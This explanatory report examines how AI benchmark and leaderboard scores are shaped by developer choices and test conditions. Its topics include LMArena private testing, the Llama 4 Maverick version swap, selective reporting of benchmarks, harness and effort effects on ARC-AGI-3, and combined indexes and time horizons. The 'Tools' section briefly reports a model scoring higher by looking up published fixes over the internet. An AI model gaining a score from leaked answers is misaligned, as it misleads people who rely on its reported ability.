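LMArena and the researchers also disagreed about how much of the leaderboard's data went to open models. LMArena gave the share as 40.9% and criticized the researchers for putting it at 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. The published paper's total including open-weight models such as Llama is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort ratings because the mix of prompts changes over time. English made up more than 80% of prompts in April 2023 and only about half by January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would never get credit for its Russian. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

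### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private versions of a model, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. If a rating is based on votes cast before the model's release, Arena now marks it as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a rating on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will release. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

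These rules deal with lucky ratings and swapped models, but Arena has not adopted the researchers' two strictest proposals, to publish every score permanently and to set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time. It also still gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve the models.

The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a developer choose the system prompt for a publicly released model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, so a developer could have asked for longer or friendlier answers without changing the model. The October version no longer includes this permission, so developers may no longer have this option.

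### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the Maverick model with a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The post attributed that rating to "an experimental chat version", which differed from the version people could download.

Users soon noticed that the downloaded model behaved differently. LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it.

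The fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly the same rating. The ranking also put the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. But customers who chose Maverick because it ranked second could not get the version that was ranked. Nathan Lambert called the results "fake" for that reason in Interconnects' *Llama 4*.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This goes further than the LMArena case because it suggests that no single model produced all the scores Meta published.

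LeCun was senior enough to know, but he wasn't a direct participant. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He also openly disagreed with the company about its direction. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, had denied a different accusation in 2025, that the team trained on test sets.

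Outsiders can partly check LeCun's claim by testing the released model. Meta reported 69.8% for Maverick on the science test GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI measured 67.0% in its own run, a difference of one standard error. So there is no sign that Meta used a special version for that benchmark.

### Choosing which benchmarks to report

If two equally good models take 16 tests, each will probably lead on about eight by luck alone. Either developer could publish only the tests its model won, and every published score would be correct.

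*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers couldn't compare those scores with figures from a rival's launch. Developers may have picked tests on which their models beat the competition, but the pattern could also arise because some of them sell specialised products and new benchmarks take time to spread.

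Dropping a test looks more suspicious when the developer has just used it. The blog post *State of Benchmarks* notes that OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.2 but not for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model released about a week later, and asks whether the Codex model scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had not yet published the audit that gave it a good reason to abandon the test.

Anthropic left SWE-bench Pro out of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 but reported it again for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had no obvious bad result to hide, since Opus 4.6 scored only 1.3 points below the best model in DeepSeek's comparison.

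A missing score is weak evidence of a poor result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did not report scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models look strongest. Frontier models had nearly reached the maximum on both tests, so their developers had little reason to report those scores. But the study warns that developers can also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

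Missing scores are more informative when several developers leave out the same ability. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the announcements of four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, for seven tests of whether a model can use information from anywhere in a long text. The main results tables contained none of the 28 possible scores, but they contained 20 of 28 for seven tests of coding and agent work. DeepSeek did report MRCR, another long-text test, so the gap shows a preference for certain tests rather than a complete omission of long-text results.

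How well Llama 4 appeared to handle long text depended on the test. Meta advertised that the smaller model, Scout, could handle 10 million tokens. As evidence, it cited one test of finding a planted piece of text and another of predicting code. Fiction.live, a story website, asked questions that required following a plot and keeping track of what each character knew. The Decoder reports that with 120,000 tokens of text, Scout got 15.6% right, the larger Maverick 28.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%.

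Developers can also choose a weak comparison. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that each claimed reinforcement learning had improved a model's reasoning. The papers had given the original models much lower scores than other researchers had reported, and the gains disappeared when compared against the proper scores.

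The mix of subjects in a test can change which of two models scores higher. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly assembled 1,000-item tests from the same large collection, using four different mixes of subjects. The overall ranking stayed broadly similar, but some pairs of models changed places.

### Training for the format

Many tests require answers in a fixed form. Artificial Analysis initially marked some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong because they were written as "The best answer is A" instead of in the expected wording. After Artificial Analysis began accepting that phrase, Scout's score on the firm's combined index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, although the models themselves had not changed.

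A developer can gain those seven points by training its model only to use the expected wording. This training would make the score more accurate, because the lower score resulted from a marking error. Training on a test's typical tasks is harder to judge. Practice on small programming repairs probably makes a model better at real repairs too, but the benefit may shrink when the tasks change. That would fit the lower scores on MaxxBench's altered coding tasks, although memorised items could also explain part of the drop.

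Singh and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain from training on Arena's data. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
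|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the score on MMLU, the academic exam, fell slightly, so the training taught the model to answer Arena-style prompts without improving its academic knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a model as the judge, so the experiment can't show how much the rating from human votes would rise. That objection is fair, though the researchers note that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with rankings from human votes. Even with a lower MMLU score, a model that handles typical users' questions better may also be a better chatbot.

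### Training for the judges' tastes

Voters often prefer longer answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes on ten models that AI agents had trained. Lists and bold text were more strongly associated with winning than length was, and headings had no association with it.

But length isn't always an advantage. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses preference data in which the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940. In most pairs the two answers were about equally long, so length could hardly have decided the choice. A developer gains most from longer answers when its rivals still write short ones.

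Arena tries to correct for presentation with an option called style control. It adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, which then becomes

log(odds that i beats j) = log π_i − log π_j + γ × (style of i − style of j)

where γ measures how strongly voters favour that style. The strengths π then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. With style control on, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped from second to fifth place. In *RSI Arena*, the correction reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 to 208 points.

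The correction can also remove credit for real quality. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a full answer to a hard question may need to be long. If better models also tend to format their answers better, γ will absorb some of their advantage. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, found that the effects of formatting, length and language overlap heavily. It also notes that the original work on style control could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of a good answer.

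In *RSI Arena*, correcting the ratings for style did not make them agree better with independent tests. Their correlation with progress on benchmarks was 0.73 before the correction and 0.72 after it. If style were mainly a distortion, the correlation should have risen, though ten models are too few to detect a modest improvement.

### Optimisation and deception

Companies routinely test several versions of a product and sell the one customers like best. LMArena defended private testing on those grounds in a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if the tests help models suit millions of people's preferences. A developer that releases the winning version and reports the rating it receives after release has deceived nobody. The rating becomes misleading if the developer releases a different version, or if readers treat popularity with Arena's voters as a measure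 of general ability.

Meta's launch post did mention the experimental version, so Meta didn't hide the switch completely. But few readers would have understood from that phrase that they couldn't download the second-place model. Outsiders have only LeCun's second-hand account of whether Meta's staff intended to mislead readers.

Outsiders can usually check whether a reported score is real. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond with its own test results. For seven of the models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores differed by at most 2.8 points. The developer's score was higher for five of them, but the average difference was 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. These results cover only one benchmark and one model per developer, but they fit the view in Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that outright fraud is rare and that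 choosing favourable benchmarks and methods is easier.

Outsiders can't see how many versions or runs a developer tried on its own computers before it published a score. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's versions on Arena because Arena shows them to the public. In one study of coding agents, repeated runs of the same model on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of ten such runs would be about 2.3 points above the model's average, which is more than the gaps between many leading models. A single independent run wouldn't be enough to tell whether a developer had reported only its best run, because the independent score would vary by about as much.

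Outsiders also cannot tell from a high score whether a developer trained for a particular test or improved the ability behind it. They would need to know what the training data contained, and developers often disclose less about that over time. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared successive releases within 17 model families and found that disclosure about training fell more often than it rose. Its sample is not representative of all models, and older releases have had longer to accumulate documentation, which may explain some of the decline.

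## How test settings change the score

The conditions of a test sometimes affect the score as much as the model does. Anyone who runs a test can state these conditions, whereas few developers disclose their training data. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same set of puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Most of the difference came from the harness. Scores also depend on the model's tools, its effort setting, the memory of the machine it works on, and any limits on time and spending.

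### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A model has to learn the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game by playing, so its score depends heavily on how much it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features from the model's developer. With Astra, this harness preserves the private reasoning the model produces before each move and condenses the record when it gets too long (called compaction).

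OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why retained reasoning and compaction make such a difference. In July, OpenAI's staff investigated why the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a list of moves with brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. With both settings on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

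OpenAI had an interest in finding a harness that made its model look better. But ARC Prize then ran its own comparison, with Astra at six effort settings on the games it keeps from the public:

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points | $26,100 | $17,300 |
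| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter alone added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, which TNW notes is 34 points more than its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished almost four times as fast.

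ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models. The harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so a difference between two scores comes from the models and not from features their developers built around them. The foundation also believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It defines such an intelligence as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human.

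Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. With the Standard harness, the one used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about 55 points higher than Sol, but the other 37 points came from changing the harness and effort setting.

A good enough harness may stop the test from distinguishing between models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, a model that scored 30.16% with the Standard harness. Only ARC Prize can run the games used for the 30.16% score, so Strands presumably used the public games, on which a company can keep adjusting its harness until it scores well. If the claim is right, Astra's 32-point lead over Opus 5 with the Standard harness disappears when each model gets a harness that suits it.

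The near-zero scores of early 2026 may therefore partly reflect poor memory in the harness, though nobody has shown how much. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and even at three times that score it would barely be able to play.

The harness affects scores less on coding tests, but the effect is still larger than the gaps between most leading models. In its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, Epoch AI reports that switching harness changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the harness affected scores on agent tests more than any other part of the set-up.

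### Tools

Web search and a code interpreter raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 40.0% to 53.1%, or about 330 more correct answers. Without tools, it scored eight points below Gemini 3 Deep Think, but a table that compared Opus's score with tools to Deep Think's score without them could show Opus almost five points ahead.

A code interpreter can also change what a test measures. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs as it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for the combat rules and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing them with those of human testers, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

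Internet access is also a tool, and it can let a model look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor blocked access to published fixes.

### Effort and budgets

On the October 2026 index from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 points at its low effort setting and 58 at its maximum. The cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04, so the score rose by an average of about seven points for each doubling of the cost.

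The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored one point lower than Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Terra at maximum effort cost $0.96 per task, slightly less than Opus 5.5 at low effort, and was among the ten highest-scoring models. The top-ranked model is therefore a poor choice for a buyer who can spend only a dollar per task. A slightly larger budget allows better options, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at $1.27 per task.

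A higher effort setting can cost less to run. With ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra's maximum setting was the cheapest of the six, perhaps because better planning saved moves. The "none" setting scored twice as high as "low", but the 18-point gap is about the margin of error on 55 games, so it may be luck.

Testers also have to decide when to stop a model that keeps working. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows two million tokens of new text and 20 million of text the model has already processed. After every turn, the harness shows the model how much of this budget remains. When the model exceeds a limit, Epoch grades the code as it stands. Models rarely reach these limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

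Upgrading a test setup can raise scores in a way that looks like progress in AI. On 12 February 2026, Epoch improved its harness, test environments and token limits together, and key models scored significantly higher when it tested them again. Combining Epoch's January and March scores in one chart would have made that rise look like an improvement in newer models, so Epoch's default chart shows only results since the upgrade.

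### Memory, servers and time limits

Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated part of a computer with a fixed amount of memory. If the agent's programs need more, the system shuts the container down and the attempt fails. Anthropic's engineers noticed this problem when their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

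Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) attributes the mismatch between the company's scores and the official leaderboard's to how strictly each tester enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic had treated the recommendations as hard limits, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. The company's engineers then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource levels. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

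Raising resources to three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four points, because the additional memory was now helping the model solve tasks.

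One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data science packages, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use little memory to models that make good use of heavy software.

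SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points on agent benchmarks unless the test conditions match. That threshold is too low for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has only 89 tasks and therefore a much wider margin of error.

Anthropic lists time limits as another hidden influence on scores but did not measure their effect. With a time limit, the score depends partly on how fast the servers are. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though they never checked this formally. Unlike a developer, an outside tester usually can't reserve machines for its tests.

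Outsiders who test an open-weight model also have to choose a company to run it. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond using different companies' servers and found that results varied by company for every model. Some servers returned errors or empty answers, and others cut long answers off before the advertised limit. Amazon's service didn't receive the effort setting correctly from OpenRouter, the intermediary in the test, so one model performed the same at all three effort levels. The problems were worse for newer models.

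Epoch normally gets rid of errors before publishing a model's score, but to compare the servers in this experiment, it counted them as wrong answers. The connection software can also change the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service test τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

Smaller choices, such as the prompt and the randomness setting, often matter less. When Epoch varied these for one open model on GPQA Diamond, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions those differences could be due to chance.

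### Several attempts at each item

If a model has a chance p of solving an item on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a 34% chance becomes 88% with five attempts. Real gains are smaller because models solve some items almost every time and others never. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview averaged about 34% on SWE-bench Verified and solved 52.9% of the items at least once in five attempts.

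Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. A coding agent might write five patches and submit whichever passes the most visible tests. DeepSWE-preview would score 52.9% with perfect choices and about 34% with random ones.

A model can also answer several times and submit the majority answer, which helps on questions it usually gets right but hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If it gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

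A developer can fairly report a score from several attempts if its product also makes several attempts and chooses one. Each answer then costs several times as much, so the table should give the number of attempts. Using the benchmark's hidden tests to choose the best attempt is unfair, because customers have no answer key.

Reporting the best of several settings raises a score. Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six results with the Provider Adapter, and the six averaged 98.3%.

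### Developers' scores and outside runs

The table compares developers' own scores for three models from early 2026 with scores that other organisations published.

| Model | Benchmark | Developer's score | Other score | Source and conditions of the other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 56.7% | Center for AI Safety; different harness, published fixes blocked |
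| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 57.7% | 54.7% | Center for AI Safety; OpenAI's harness, published fixes blocked |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77.3% | 64.7% | Google DeepMind's model card; Terminus-2 harness |

The two outside results on SWE-bench Pro differ from the developers' figures by about three points, in opposite directions. Chance or the change in conditions could explain both differences. Opus 4.6 is ahead of GPT-5.4 in the outside results but behind it in the developers' figures. The 12.6-point gap for GPT-5.3-Codex is consistent with the change of harness. That comparison is less independent than the others because it comes from Google, a rival of OpenAI, although Google also listed OpenAI's higher figure.

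Epoch's scores on GPQA Diamond closely matched the developers', but in that test the harness does little more than pass the question to the model. On an agent benchmark, a large gap between a developer's score and an independent one isn't evidence of dishonesty unless both tests used the same harness and other settings.

Some seemingly important differences in method have little effect on the score. For example, leaving out the 16 SWE-bench Verified items that Epoch excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

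Independent testing is expensive. The 12 Astra results above cost about $358,500 in total. ARC Prize and the Center for AI Safety are non-profits, and Artificial Analysis is a company that works with some of the developers it ranks. Epoch takes money from companies with a stake in its work. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and OpenRouter provided the credits for the server comparison that included its own service, though Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

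Taxpayers fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers give it access to unreleased models, often with some safeguards removed. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a second-hand account, puts its budget at $10 million a year. That would pay for about 28 sets of tests like ARC Prize's on Astra if the center spent the money on nothing else. The same account reports that the center had stopped publishing its regular safety assessments by August.

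### What a comparable report includes

CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards institute. On 30 January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, buyers and outside evaluators. NIST invited comments until the end of March.

In its draft best practices, NIST recommends that testers record what they want to measure and how they will use the result. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) reports that they should also document the settings, including the effort level and the randomness of the model's word choice. It gives the example of an agent with a budget of 500,000 weighted input and output tokens. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), NIST wants testers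 to control costs, because more reasoning can inflate a score, and to think carefully before allowing internet access. It also wants them to publish margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports two further recommendations from NIST. The first is to publish the result on each item as well as the total, so that readers can compare two models item by item. The second is to release transcripts, which NIST describes as an emerging practice. Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including every tool call and intermediate result. The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from τ-bench and found that the most common violation was charging or refunding customers the wrong amount, which the final scores didn't reveal.

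The researchers object that NIST treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. A single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that fails a random 30%, which is much harder to use because its owner can't know which tasks to give to someone else. The researchers ran each task five times on 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They also recommend testing with reworded instructions, because agents often coped with server failures but failed when the same request was phrased differently. They call their findings preliminary, and they are promoting their own measure of reliability.

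Evaluators in other countries already cite NIST's guidance. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own advice on automated tests. The advice refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents for the additional problems of testing agents, such as harness design.

By these standards, a writer who wanted to make Astra's lower score comparable would report that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games at maximum effort with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. ARC Prize publishes all of these details but no margin of error.

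### The case for the developer's own harness

Two of the principles in NIST's draft, comparability between models and relevance to real use, can require different harnesses. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them in conditions few customers would choose.

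This argument is strong for retained reasoning and compaction, because any customer can switch them on and OpenAI did not create them for puzzle games. It is much weaker for a harness tuned to a particular benchmark. Epoch warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning to the test and makes models hard to compare. It recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what AI can do.

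ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both its harnesses. The 99.9% score is probably more relevant to someone who plays a long game with Astra through OpenAI's own products. A company that connects Astra to its own software could get a result closer to 62.7% if that software discards the model's reasoning between steps.

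## Combined indexes and time horizons

A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models released a year apart. The best models soon approach the maximum score, developers stop reporting old tests, and a new harness can change a score more than a new model does. Three organisations therefore publish one number per model. Artificial Analysis averages scores on several tests. Epoch AI jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

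### The Artificial Analysis average

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's test scores, so ten more points on a test with a weight of 15% add 1.5 points to the index. Version 4.0, from January 2026, had ten tests, and version 5, from October, has nine. Both versions divide the tests into four groups, each with a quarter of the weight.

| Group | January 2026 (version 4.0) | October 2026 (version 5) |
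|---|---|---|
| Agents, later "knowledge work" | GDPval-AA, τ²-bench telecom | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR (long documents), IFBench (following instructions) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

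Of the tests in the January index, only AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam remain, all in revised versions, along with a newer version of Terminal-Bench. Replacing the tests keeps the index from saturating, but it also means that a score of 50 in January is not comparable to a 50 in October. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models on one continuous scale.

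An average of nine tests is steadier than any one of them, but it is less precise than it looks. Four of them, FrontierCode, CritPt and the two versions of Terminal-Bench, make up half the index and have only 40 to 132 items each. With one attempt per item, the usual formula gives the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, excluding any error from AA-Briefcase, which uses Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis runs the four small tests three to five times, which reduces the error somewhat. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

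The choice of weights could also reverse the order of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Opus is four points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis dropped FrontierCode and gave its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would gain 1.2 points on Opus. Six models each lead at least one of the nine tests, so the separate scores are more useful to a buyer with one kind of work in mind.

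Any fault in a test also affects the average, in proportion to the test's weight. If leaked questions add 20 points to a model's score on HLE-Diamond, they add two points to its index. The index is also narrow in that nearly all its tests use English text.

### Epoch's scale of ability and difficulty

A simple average is fair only if every model takes every test. Examiners have long had a similar problem with students who sit different exams, and they solve it with a method called item response theory. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

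expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how fast scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

Epoch compares the ARC-AGI puzzles with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. At an ability of 150, it should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

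Solving the formula for ability gives

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

where s is the score. Suppose model A scores 75% on a test with a difficulty of 130, model B scores 25% on a test with a difficulty of 155, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. Since ln 3 is about 1.1, A's ability is 130 + 11 = 141 and B's is 155 − 11 = 144. B is slightly stronger despite its much lower score, and the two models never took the same test. Epoch does need other models that took both tests, because their results show how much harder one test is than the other.

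With this method, a benchmark that all the newest models have nearly solved can still help measure weaker ones, so Epoch can extend its record without starting over. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of ability.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. If the top score rose steadily between GPT-5 and Astra, the best model of March 2026 would have scored about 159. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

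Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune their models to the benchmarks in its index. It suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the index understates how far behind those models are. Some scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

Epoch's formula assumes that scores can rise to 100% and has no term for faulty items. OpenAI's audit implied that even a perfect model would score only about 76% on SWE-bench Pro unless it guessed or remembered what the tests required. The formula would count the missing 24% as a lack of ability. Epoch fits the difficulty and slope to real scores, which can offset some of this distortion but can't account for a ceiling below 100%.

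### How METR measures a time horizon

An ECI score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. METR wanted a unit that outsiders could picture, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it and taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8) = 4). If there is no usable time, an expert estimates one. The models then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

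METR fits a curve to each model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

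METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The model's 80% horizon is therefore only about 1 hour and 10 minutes, since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1. The same curve gives it a 75% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is often misread as the length of time an agent can work alone.

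### Values and trends in early 2026

The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the estimate for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
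| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

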